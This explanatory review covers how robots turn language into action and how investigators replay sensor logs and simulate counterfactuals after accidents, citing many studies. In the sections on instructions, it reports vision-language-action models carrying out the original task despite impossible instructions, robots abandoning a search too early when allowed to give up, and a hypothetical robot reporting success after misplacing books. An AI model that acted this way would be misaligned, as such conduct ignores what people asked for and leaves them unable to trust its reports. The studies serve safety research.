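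On this task, functions the language model wrote in a single attempt gave 58.3% success on average, compared with 2.3% without any added reward and 100% with a reward written by a person. When the model could revise its function after seeing diagnostics from a short training run, success rose to 97.6%. Revision may have contributed less than this increase suggests, because the revising model had also received a list of common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same guidance, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

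### Two ways to turn a sentence into movement

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that a command like "clean this up" leaves out what to clean, where, how and when. Most robots that take such commands use one of two designs.

In the first, a language model writes a program. According to *HuGo* (2026), Code as Policies was the first system to show that a language model could write working robot programs by combining ready-made functions for perception and control. Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas (2024), in *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains*, give their language model functions such as "go to a room", "pick up an object" and "ask a person a question". If asked to find a coffee mug, the model can infer that the mug is probably in the kitchen and write a program that looks there first. The guess appears in the program as an instruction to go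 to the kitchen, which a person can read and object to.

The second design is a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that repeatedly takes in camera images and a sentence and outputs the robot's next small movement. Because there is no program to read, the first visible sign that the network has in effect selected the wrong mug may be the arm moving towards it.

### Leaving words out

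Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, tested the first design with instructions of different lengths. Eight language models wrote code for a simulated arm, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and instruction. The success rates for putting rubbish in a bin included:

| Instruction | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and action ("throw the rubbish") | 24% | 64% | 70% | 50% |
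| Purpose added ("drop the rubbish into the bin") | 30% | 82% | 80% | 59% |
| Limits of the arm's workspace also added | 40% | 86% | 90% | 69% |

With the shortest instructions, models often put the steps in an unreasonable order, such as opening the gripper before moving to the bin. Models also often sent the arm towards an object that the camera could see but the arm could not reach.

With the shortest instruction, the better models succeeded much more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that they were better at filling in what it left out. But the full instruction still helped them at least as much, adding 22 points for GPT-4o and 20 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

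Some of the improvement may come from justified refusals, because the researchers counted a trial with the full instruction as a success if the model explained that the object was out of reach. The models are also old, and newer ones may well need fewer words.

### Asking for the impossible

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight vision-language-action models with instructions that nobody could carry out. They reworded simulated tasks the models had learned so that each instruction contradicted itself, named an absent object, misdescribed the scene or asked for something physically impossible. They tried each of the 1,413 conflicting instructions from five starting positions and, for comparison, ran each model on the original instruction from the same position.

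The models succeeded in 78.7% to 99.0% of runs with valid instructions, and still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of runs with conflicting ones. The model with the highest figure, π0.5, was barely affected by self-contradictory instructions, completing the original task in 93.8% of those runs, compared with 95.0% when the instruction made sense.

Even when the robot did not complete the task, it could still have started it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model could do the valid task but did not finish it under the conflicting instruction. On average, the arm still made between 59% and 74% of its normal approach towards the original object.

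Telling the models to check the instruction first and stop if something was wrong did not reliably help. With this warning, the model OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 points less often under conflicting instructions, but did 20.2 points worse on valid ones.

Other experiments suggest that these models often don't use the sentence to work out what the person would want, even when the result may suit that person. If somebody asks for the red mug and there is only a blue one, for example, bringing the blue mug may be exactly what they want. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model that received images but no instructions. On three of the four parts of LIBERO, the benchmark that Hou and colleagues adapted, it succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, close to the 92.0% to 98.8% of a model that also received the sentence. On the fourth part, where one scene can go with several tasks, it succeeded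 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model that received the sentence.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern for π0.5. With an empty instruction, it succeeded 31.6% of the time on one part of LIBERO and 5.8% of the time on the part with ambiguous scenes. The researchers could identify the kind of instruction from the network's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, so the information was present but had little influence when the scene already indicated a task.

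A robot that completes the original task is therefore probably often repeating what it learned to do in a familiar scene. LIBERO encourages this by pairing most scenes with a single task, and a robot trained on more varied data might rely more on the words. But *LangForce* found signs of the same shortcut in two larger and more varied datasets.

A robot that is allowed to refuse an instruction may refuse too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies mobile robots sent to find objects that are not there. Such a robot may search indefinitely or settle for something similar. When researchers simply added "not found" to the available actions, the robot could give up before it had searched enough to establish that the object was missing.

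### Do capable models shrink the problem?

One view is that capable models reduce specification errors because they can fill in what people usually mean, such as that coffee mugs are normally in the kitchen. The opposing view is that an omission in a hand-written program can at least be found, whereas a model fills the gap with a guess that nobody sees. Schlesinger and colleagues lend support to both views. They value language models for filling in commonsense details, but describe the resulting program as resting on a best guess about the world.

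The first view has good evidence when the missing information is a fact that the robot can check. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) describes CLUE, a robot system that guesses what an incomplete request requires and then looks around to test its guesses. Its success rate was within 7 percentage points of an ideal comparison policy's and four times that of a language-model planner that got no feedback during the task. Methods that built a detailed map first and consulted it afterwards succeeded about a third as often as CLUE. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking guesses as well as from making good ones.

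Guesses about what somebody wants are harder to check than guesses about where something is. If the robot looks in the kitchen and the mug isn't there, it can look elsewhere. Schlesinger and colleagues also consider a request to gather all the books in a house and return them "to where they belong", which could mean an office or a bedroom. A robot that takes them all to the wrong room encounters no error and reports success.

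General knowledge also does not include local rules. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) imagine a caregiver who gives a robot the goal "lunch delivered". The resident is usually in the recreation area at midday, but the care home requires residents to eat in their rooms. If the planner does not have this rule, the robot could take lunch to the recreation area and still meet its goal. Their system shows users the planned actions before the robot starts, and a study with 32 people found that this helped them write better programs.

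On this evidence, capable models reduce errors caused by missing facts, provided the robot can look for those facts. The evidence better supports the worry about hidden guesses when a wish is unstated or a request is impossible. That worry applies most strongly to vision-language-action models, which produce no plan for anyone to inspect. None of these experiments compared a hand-written program with a sentence on the same job, so they cannot show whether using sentences leads to fewer unwanted results overall.

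## How can a decision be traced by replaying recorded sensor data?

If a robot has recorded every input to its software, engineers can feed the recording back into the same software and reproduce its decisions. They can then pause at the decision that interests them and examine the software's internal state. This is useful because a vision-language-action model doesn't produce a readable plan, and even a hand-written program rarely records why it issued a command. Engineers call the technique deterministic replay, and first developed it to find bugs in programs that behaved differently from one run to the next.

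### The same state and the same events

A robot's software has a state, which is everything it remembers at a given moment. For the cart, the state is what it is currently doing and how long it has stood still. Events arrive one at a time, such as a sensor reading, a message from another program or a tick of the clock. Each event can change the state and produce a command:

(sₖ₊₁, cₖ) = f(sₖ, eₖ)

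Here f is the program, sₖ is its state before event eₖ, and cₖ is the resulting command. If f always gives the same result for the same state and event, the starting state s₀ and the first event e₀ determine s₁, which together with e₁ determines s₂, and so on up to the decision under investigation. A recording of s₀ and all the events in order is therefore enough to recover every later state and command.

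Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, use a similar model of robot software, in which the current time is an input. A program that reads the clock during a replay will get the wrong time unless the replay supplies the recorded one. Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux (2000), in *Execution replay and debugging*, also include files, network data and other results from the operating system as inputs. Interrupts, which make a processor pause its current task to handle something else, are harder to replay because they have to arrive at exactly the right moment.

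When several programs share data, engineers can record every value that each program read, or only the order in which the programs took their turns. Recording values lets them rerun one program by itself, but it takes a lot of space. Ronsse and colleagues cite a method that produced 1 MB of log per second on a VAX, a computer from the 1970s and 1980s, and consider it impractical. Recording the order takes much less space, because the programs regenerate the values when they run again. The log still has to contain the sensor readings, because a rerun cannot regenerate, for example, the distance to a pallet that somebody has since moved.

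### From the command back to the reading

A replay usually goes like this:

1. While the robot works, a recorder stores every input with a timestamp, along with the commands that the software gave.
2. From time to time, the recorder also saves the software's state. A saved state is called a checkpoint.
3. After an incident, an investigator loads a checkpoint from before the decision into the same version of the software, with the same settings.
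4. The investigator feeds in the recorded inputs in their original order and checks that the software gives the recorded commands.
5. At the command in question, the investigator pauses the run, finds the rule that produced the command and reads the values that the rule used. The investigator can then work back to the readings that set those values.

Pausing live software to inspect it changes the timing of everything that follows. A programmer can pause the software during a replay without causing this problem, because it reads the time from the log.

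Some systems replay the commands instead of the inputs. In *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022), a robot repeated its recorded arm and wheel movements so that people could see what it had done earlier. This can help a bystander understand a mistake, but it can't show which rule caused it, because the software doesn't make the decision again. The movements also drift, and in one replay the robot stopped a few centimetres from where it should have.

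To trace the cart's decision, suppose its recorder saved a checkpoint at t = 0 and then stored 50 readings a second. The replay would go as follows:

| Time | Logged reading | Time stood still | Rule that applies | Replayed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.42 m | 0 s | Reading is below 0.5 m | Stand still |
| 9.98 s | 0.42 m | 9.98 s | Reading is below 0.5 m | Stand still |
| 10 s | 0.42 m | 10 s | Stopped for 10 seconds | Reverse 1 m |
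| 10.32 s | 0.50 m | – | Metre not yet finished | Keep reversing |
| 12.4 s | 1.02 m | – | Metre not yet finished | Keep reversing |

The investigator pauses the replay at 10 s and finds that the reversing rule fired because the timer had reached its limit. The timer had been running since the distance reading fell below 0.5 m, and the reading was low because the sensor had correctly measured the distance to the pallet.

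The investigator then compares the replayed commands with the written specification and finds that they match. This rules out an implementation fault, at least for this run. A match between the replayed and logged commands would not have ruled one out, because faulty code produces the same wrong commands when it is replayed. With the mistyped threshold of 0.05 m, for example, the cart would drive forward in both the log and the replay, and the investigator would find the error only by checking the specification.

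However, the log does not record the person, because the cart could not sense them. If the collision stopped the cart, the reading would stay at 1.02 m instead of rising to 1.42 m. An investigator could infer from this that the cart probably hit something, but would need another source to learn that it was a person. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with volunteers, in which the investigators interviewed the person wearing the exoskeleton and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the robot's log.

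Even when someone has been injured, the replay shows only which rule fired, not whether that rule caused the injury or whether another rule would have prevented it.

### Recording a factory robot

The cart has only one sensor and three rules, but Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003) tested whether replay is practical for a large robot. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, they describe adding it to the control system of ABB's industrial robots, which had about 2.5 million lines of code divided into about 70 tasks that took turns on the processor. They also tried the recording part on a Saab radar warning system for military aircraft.

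Most of the recording functions went into the operating system and the layers that every task used for messages and for input and output, which avoided going through all the code. The software also recorded the internal state of the three tasks that ran most often. After a failure, a program called the Historian identified the usable log entries. Another program, the Time Traveler, then forced the software through the recorded sequence on the robot's own computer.

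To replay an interrupt, the Time Traveler has to interrupt the task at the same point in the program as before. The address of the current instruction isn't enough to identify that point, because a loop runs the same instruction many times. The recorder therefore also stored a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of the task's working memory. The checksum usually differs from one pass through the loop to the next, but this isn't guaranteed.

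| | ABB robot | Saab radar warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Internal state of 3 out of about 70 | Messages between 20 out of about 90 |
| Processor time to record the order of tasks | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Processor time to record data | About 3% | 1.9% |
| Amount recorded | 2 MB per second | 12–15 kB per second |

This overhead is low enough to leave the recorder running permanently, and Sundmark and colleagues measured it under worst-case conditions before any optimisation. The three ABB tasks accounted for more than 96% of the data flowing through the system, but a task that rarely runs can still produce the decision that matters, as the cart's reversing rule did. The study doesn't report how many real failures the tool reproduced, so it is better evidence about the overhead of recording than about the accuracy of replay.

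### When the log has lost its beginning

At 2 MB per second, the ABB recorder would produce about 7 GB of data in an hour. Like most recorders, it had a fixed amount of memory and overwrote its oldest entries. Each task had its own section of memory, and some sections filled faster than others. If one section covers the last 30 seconds and another the last 8, a replay of both tasks can go back only 8 seconds, and the Historian has to discard the earlier 22 seconds from the first section.

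A replay also needs the software's starting state. Suppose the cart's log goes back only to t = 6 s and contains no checkpoint. The investigator starts the software with its timer at zero and feeds in the readings. At 10 s the timer has reached 4 seconds, so the software keeps the cart still. The recorded readings begin to rise because the real cart was reversing. At 10.32 s they reach 0.50 m, and the software commands the cart to drive forward, towards the pallet. The code is correct and no reading is missing after 6 s, but the replay shows an accident that never happened. The investigator can detect the error only if the log also contains the original commands, which stop matching the replayed ones at 10 s.

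Huselius, Thane and Sundmark (2003), in *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems*, examine how to keep a replay starting point available. A usable starting point needs a checkpoint of the task's state and a log entry showing that the task had reached that point in the program. If all entries share one queue, a burst of new ones can push out the last checkpoint. Giving each source its own queue avoids this, but engineers must set the queue sizes in advance.

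Their solution lets the queues borrow memory from one another. When a new entry arrives, the recorder checks every queue and removes old entries from the one that can best spare them. Engineers can set a minimum for each queue so that it always holds at least one complete checkpoint. The procedure takes the same time for every entry, so it doesn't make the robot's timing less regular. Huselius and colleagues had not yet tested whether it worked better than separate queues.

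### Why a ROS recording may not repeat itself

ROS, a framework that connects a robot's separate programs by messages, includes a recording tool called rosbag. It saves the messages with their timestamps and can send them out again later. However, playing the same file into the same programs often leads to different decisions.

The file fixes what the messages contain and when the player sends them, but not when the receiving programs process them. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that looks for objects in camera images and a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects found. In one run, the detector finishes with image 3 just in time for the command at 40 milliseconds. In another, it takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the result from image 2 instead. If only the command based on image 2 causes a problem, it may not happen again when somebody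 repeats the test.

ROS programs consist largely of callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, trace the variation in the current version, ROS 2, to how it schedules them:

- When several callbacks become ready at about the same time, their order depends on which message happens to arrive first.
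- If data reach a program by two routes, the faster route depends on computing times and network delays.
- Two timers with the same period can be out of step by a different amount in each run, because each one starts when its own program has finished loading.

In a benchmark of 24 programs modelled on Autoware, a software package for self-driving cars, the planner received data from six other programs, which makes 15 pairs. Over 20 one-minute runs, the order in which data reached the planner was unstable for 12 of the pairs, meaning that the share of cases in which one program's data came before the other's shifted by more than 10 percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order in one run was the opposite of the usual order in another. These were fresh runs, but the order can vary in the same way when a recorded file is replayed through the same programs.

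A car's safety can depend on the order in which it processes messages. Teper and colleagues describe earlier work on Autoware in which a car is told to stop and then reverse. If the car processes the second message before it has stopped, it may try to reverse at high speed. If the messages happened to arrive in the right order during a replay, the investigator would see nothing wrong.

### Making every run the same

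*RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) removes this variation by not running the programs in parallel. The software library loads all of a robot's ROS 2 programs into a single process, cuts them off from outside messages and gives them a simulated clock. It runs every callback that is ready, one at a time and in order of arrival, including those triggered by messages that other callbacks have just sent. When nothing is left to run, it moves the clock forward to the next timer. A slow callback makes the simulation take longer but doesn't change the order in which callbacks run.

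To test this, the researchers built a set of programs that would reveal any change in the order of callbacks. Each program held a number, which every callback scrambled using the time, the previous number and any incoming data. If two callbacks swapped places, the final numbers would almost certainly differ. Each callback also paused for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. The researchers ran the test 100 times on each of six processors, from a small ARM chip to server processors, and all 600 runs ended with identical numbers.

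In another test, a recorded drive was replayed through KISS-ICP, a program that works out a vehicle's path from laser scans. With ordinary ROS 2, one processor gave the same result every time, but on two others the errors varied noticeably between runs. On the ARM chip, the program lost track of the vehicle because the processor couldn't keep up. With RSLCPP, every run on every processor gave the same result.

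This is very useful for testing software, but it can mislead an accident investigator. The ARM chip's failure was real, but it disappeared in RSLCPP because the simulated clock waited for the slow processor. If a robot with that chip had lost its way and hit somebody, the replay would have shown it following its path correctly. Sagmeister and colleagues let engineers add artificial delays to messages, but an investigator would need to know how long the delays were when the accident happened. They say RSLCPP is meant for research, debugging and testing, not for making deployed robots more predictable.

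So identical reruns may not match the original run. To get a match, the robot has to either record the order in which its callbacks ran, much as the ABB recorder did for tasks, or follow a fixed order from the start. Teper and colleagues fix the order by converting ROS 2 programs so that Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs, controls when each callback runs. In their Autoware benchmark, the order of all 15 pairs was then the same in all 20 runs.

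A fixed order can make the robot slower to respond. The average time from a laser scan to the resulting control signal was about 101 milliseconds in every run under Lingua Franca. In ordinary ROS 2, once the programs had started up, the average ranged from 3 to 87 milliseconds across runs. The method also excludes some common designs, such as several programs sending messages on the same channel.

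Huang and colleagues make each callback read its inputs at a fixed instant and deliver its outputs after a fixed delay, however long the computation takes. They prove that the behavior then doesn't depend on the computer, provided each callback always gives the same output for the same input. The evidence for RSLCPP, by contrast, comes from tests. So far Huang and colleagues' tool only runs simulations, and code that preserves this behavior on a real robot is future work. *Retriever* (2026), a framework for robots that handle objects, also relies on explicit clocks. In a simulation of a bouncing ball, it produced identical traces in 100 runs, while ordinary message passing with simulated delays produced varying ones.

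### What else breaks a replay

Investigators may lack an input they need for the replay. In an extreme case, the Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent. More often, the recorder leaves out one signal among many. Sundmark and colleagues found that they had to examine carefully which data the software would recompute and which came from outside. They had begun looking at ways to use the recorded values to narrow down what the missing ones could have been.

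The recording may also be missing part of the state. To save space, the ABB recorder skipped values that had not changed during test runs. If one of these changed later in a factory, the replay would use the wrong value. If a program relies on a large database, copying the whole database at every checkpoint takes too long.

The software may have changed since the incident. Waymo, for example, updated its cars the day after the reported freeway incident near Burlingame. A replay in the updated software could show the cars avoiding the closure, but it would not explain the original decision. Investigators therefore need an exact copy of the old version, including its settings, its maps and, for a learned model, the trained network.

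Recording takes time, which can change the order of events. If engineers switch on a recorder only after a failure, the failure may therefore not recur. Programmers call a bug that disappears when they try to observe it a "Heisenbug". Ronsse and colleagues conclude that the only way to guarantee a correct replay of a faulty run is to leave the recorder on all the time. The robot may behave slightly differently than it would without a recorder, but the log will contain the run that failed.

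Reproducing a failure has long been difficult in robotics. In a 2015 survey (Wienke and Wrede, 2017, *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*), developers said they relied mostly on printed messages, log files and simulation. Two of the 21 who described a typical bug said they had never understood it or had understood it only by accident.

### What recorders have to keep

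Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should have an equivalent that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it "ethical" because they considered it irresponsible to use robots around people without one.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder stores sensor readings, the position the software set for each motor, the position the motor reached, and the robot's decisions, with reasons if possible. In one example, a robot turns left after an infrared sensor on its right gives a raised reading, and the record includes the reason "obstacle detected". Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. Because robots differ so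 much, nearly all fields are optional, including the one for decisions.

Such a record would help explain the cart's accident, but it would not be detailed enough to replay. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data about once every 2 seconds. For the cart, this could give a reading of 0.42 m at 10 s and 0.92 m at 12 s, with nothing in between, although the software used many readings in that time. The record would also include only the reason that the software was programmed to write down. "Stopped for 10 seconds" would be accurate, but it would leave out the assumption that the floor behind the cart was empty.

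IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published in 2021 by the engineering organisation IEEE, grades robots by how much they reveal to different groups of people. For accident investigators, the draft's first level required only a recording device, and a higher level required the recorder to store the reasons for high-level decisions. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could tell from the event recorders in driverless cars what had gone wrong but not why. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft, explains that the draft described what the recorder should do only in very general terms.

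Rules for road vehicles are more definite. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires vehicles to have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight (UN News, 2026). In April, the drafters had agreed that the system must keep images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations.

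In the Cruise accident, if the taxi's impact with the pedestrian were the trigger, the images would begin 0.9 seconds after she entered the crosswalk and end 1.8 seconds before the taxi stopped for good. They would show the taxi starting to pull over. For the cart, the same window would begin at 5.4 s, after the timer had started. A rear-facing camera would show the person, but a replay would still need the timer's value at the start of the window.

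The recording is also useful only if its trigger saves the right period. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the industry associations OICA and CLEPA, warns that some of the triggers for trucks and buses are unreliable signs of a crash, so the saved period may not include the crash. According to the paper, the trigger for sudden deceleration is too sensitive. A trigger that is not sensitive enough could miss a slow collision like the cart's.

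In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, which represents automotive suppliers, objects that storing excessive or non-essential data would increase costs. A few seconds of images and well-chosen signals may well be enough to establish what happened. To rerun the decision, investigators also need a checkpoint of the software's state, every input the software used after that checkpoint, the order in which it processed those inputs, and a copy of the software.

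## Can simulation show what the robot would have done otherwise?

Once investigators can replay the cart's decision, they can test whether a different rule would have prevented the collision by changing the rule and feeding the program the same recording. This works only until the changed program gives a command that the original did not. After that, the robot would have been somewhere else, so the recorded readings no longer match what its sensors would have recorded.

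### A longer wait and an old log

Suppose the warehouse wants the cart to stand still for 30 seconds before reversing, instead of 10. An engineer changes the number and replays the log of the accident:

| Time | Logged reading | Original program | Changed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.98 s | 0.42 m | Stand still | Stand still |
| 10 s | 0.42 m | Reverse 1 m | Stand still |
| 10.32 s | 0.50 m | Keep reversing | Drive forward |
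| 12.4 s | 1.02 m | Keep reversing | Drive forward |

At 10.32 s the changed program outputs a command to drive towards a pallet that would still be only 0.42 m ahead. The logged reading had reached 0.50 m because the cart was backing away under the original program, but under the changed program it would not have moved. The engineer might reject the longer wait because it seems to make the cart ram pallets, although this fault exists only in the replay.

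Part of the replay is still valid. Both programs give the same commands until 10 s, so the changed cart would have received the same readings up to that point, and its program would then have given the command to stand still.

The later readings need correcting for the cart's new position. If the original cart has backed up by x metres at some moment and the changed cart by y metres, then

corrected reading = logged reading − x + y

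At 10.32 s, x is 0.08 m and y is 0, so the corrected reading is 0.42 m and the cart stays where it is. If nobody moves the pallet, the cart reverses at 30 s, and at 32.4 s it would hit anyone still standing 0.6 m behind it. Neither the log nor a witness can show whether anyone would still have been there, because the real cart hit the person at 12.4 s.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds a program inputs that were fixed in advance. In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what it senses next, as the correction does for the cart. A closed-loop simulator for a car must produce new camera images and laser scans for every position the car reaches, and simulate how other road users respond.

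Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that a simulator can replay the other vehicles' recorded movements if the tested car repeats its own recorded path exactly. They collected 2,636 scenes in which the tested car instead took a different turn, changed lanes or changed speed. When the other vehicles kept to their recorded movements, at least one collided with the car in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had picked scenes in which the other vehicles needed to react, so 83% is not the general failure rate of replay.

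Open-loop scores can also be a poor guide to how well a program drives. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for 83 planners, the programs that choose a car's path. One common open-loop score, which measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took, had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. The best existing open-loop method accounted for about 70% of the variation in them.

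Cao and colleagues' own method raised this to 80% by testing each planner in two stages. The planner first drives for 4 seconds from a recorded scene. It then starts again from several positions near where the human driver ended up, using images rendered in advance. Results from the positions closest to where the planner ended up count most. This tests whether the planner can recover after leaving the human's path. However, they compared their scores with those from another simulator, and they do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

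### Traffic that brakes

*AETHER* (2026), a paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues at Tongji University, measures how much replayed traffic distorts a test. Their simulator rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and renders what the tested car's sensors would pick up from its new position. The researchers ran four driving systems in 55 scenes, once with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and once with reactive traffic. In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle follows its logged path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to a standard car-following formula and afterwards catches up with its recorded timetable. The simulator also adds vehicles where traffic thins out.

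Matching runs with the same scene and starting conditions gave 656 pairs, each run lasting up to 12 seconds:

| Episodes with a collision | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

A collision counted as the tested car's fault unless the car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Under log replay, 98% of the collisions that were not its fault were rear-end collisions. The tested car was often driving more slowly than the car that made the recording, while the vehicle behind kept its recorded speed. The tested car had braked hard shortly before only 6% of these collisions, so sudden braking doesn't explain them. The collisions are artifacts of the replay, like the cart's drive towards the pallet.

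The increase in at-fault collisions was 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10. The paper's abstract says that log replay under-counts such collisions, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Its vehicles never change lanes, and they check for obstacles at every simulation step, whereas a real driver may be looking at a phone. The count of nine rear-end and similar collisions may therefore be too low. The results also depend heavily on the traffic model. When the researchers replaced their traffic with three simple simulated cars, about half of the episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse. Because the replacement also changed the number of vehicles, that share is only an upper limit on the effect of their behavior.

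### Views that no camera recorded

When a car drives past another vehicle, its cameras record only some of that vehicle's sides. If the other vehicle turns or cuts in during a simulation, the simulator has to draw sides that no camera recorded, and these often look smeared or distorted.

In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran one planner through the same 54 simulated encounters with another car twice, changing how the simulator drew that car but not how it moved. The planner avoided a collision in 12 encounters in the first run, when the car was rebuilt only from the recorded views, and in 34 in the second, when a model had filled in the car's missing sides. At least 22 of the 42 collisions in the first run therefore depended on how the simulator drew the car. Without real encounters for comparison, we can't tell whether 34 is correct.

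*AETHER* includes a test for when a planner's rendered views can be trusted. It compares how well the planner detects objects from a position beside the recorded path with how well it does on the path:

retention = detection score beside the path / detection score on the path

The views count as trusted out to the distance at which retention falls below 90%, provided the car's heading is within 10° of the recorded one. For the planner VAD, the scores were:

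| Images | Detection score | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.202 | – |
| Rendered, on the recorded path | 0.170 | 100% |
| Rendered, 2 m to the side | 0.163 | 96% |
| Rendered, 3 m to the side | 0.149 | 88% |

VAD's limit is therefore 2 m. Across the four planners, 78% of simulation steps and 64% of at-fault collisions under reactive traffic met the test. Li and colleagues blame the planner only for those collisions and report the others separately.

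The test is useful, but "trusted" means only that leaving the path has made little difference. At 2 m, VAD's score is already about a fifth lower than on real images, mostly because of losses that occur even on the recorded path. Two of the four planners produced no detections the researchers could score, so the researchers had to use a third planner's limit for both.

Imperfections in rendered images don't always affect a planner's driving much. Cao and colleagues gave a planner trained on real images a rendered version of the same scenes, and its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. The score dropped to 44.2 when the images were rendered from new positions, although the planner's ability to map its surroundings hardly changed. They attribute most of that drop to the planner's difficulty with unfamiliar positions.

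### Keeping the event in the simulation

Some simulators use a driving world model, a neural network that generates video of what a car's camera might see next. The model takes a few seconds of recorded video and a new path for the car, and generates a plausible continuation. Developers have called these videos counterfactuals, but an investigator needs to know what would have happened on one particular occasion, and a plausible video may not show that.

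The difference would matter for the Cruise accident. A simulation can show whether a slower taxi could have stopped in time only if it includes the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. A world model given only the video from before that impact might generate a version of events in which the Nissan misses her.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, describe the missing step using a three-part recipe from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

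1. Abduction: use everything in the recording, including what happened later, to work out the state of the world. For example, a red car was waiting in a side street and about to pull out.
2. Action: change what the tested car does.
3. Prediction: work out what follows in that same world.

A world model that sees only the earlier video skips the first step.

Real traffic can't be rerun to check such a prediction, so the researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 186 cases from 72 starting arrangements and ran each case three times. The first run included an event, such as a car pulling out. In the second, the same event happened, but the tested car sped up, slowed down or stopped. In the third, the tested car made the same change without the event. A world model's video scored 1 if it matched the second run and 0 if it resembled the third.

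The models Vista and DrivingWorld scored between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Their videos looked more like a world without the event. The researchers then took the later part of the recording, estimated how far away each pixel was, and redrew the scene from the tested car's new position. The world model filled in only what the recording didn't show. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70, and nearly all of the improvement came from the redrawn recording rather than the model's additions.

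The method covers only about one second after the change because the other road users follow a script, whereas over a longer period they would react. Zhang, Cui and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed, but who keeps walking in the redrawn recording. They say using such predictions to assess liability would require simulated road users that react.

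### A can that leaves its basket at 22 m/s

Simulators must also calculate what happens when objects touch. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure by LingBot-VA, the model controlling the arm.

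The fault was in PhysX, the physics software. Because of a fixed threshold in its collision detection, PhysX sometimes reported that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching. The typical false overlap was 21.5 mm, and PhysX removed it in a single step of 0.004 s. That takes a speed of about 5.4 m/s, which is enough to throw a can out of a basket.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a monitor that flags an object when a contact sets it moving faster than gravity or the robot could. On five tasks that involved putting objects into containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an artifact. They then replayed the recorded arm movements exactly, but limited how fast PhysX could push the flagged object out of an overlap. The limit applied only from 0.1 s before the artifact to 0.2 s after it.

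| Original episodes | Number | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an artifact | 40 | 21 succeeded |
| Successes with an artifact | 19 | 10 failed |
| Episodes without an artifact | 133 | No change |

LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The last row shows that the limit alone did not change outcomes.

These reruns have the same weakness as the changed cart's replay. The recorded arm movements were responses to a can that had flown away, and LingBot-VA might have moved the arm differently if the can had stayed put. The researchers therefore also corrected the threshold and ran 100 new episodes in which the model controlled the arm and could respond to what happened. It succeeded in 98 of them, compared with 89 of 100 with the original software. The new episodes can't be matched one by one with the old ones, because the model chooses new actions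 each time.

A correction can also change the task. When the researchers left the speed limit on for whole episodes, success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%.

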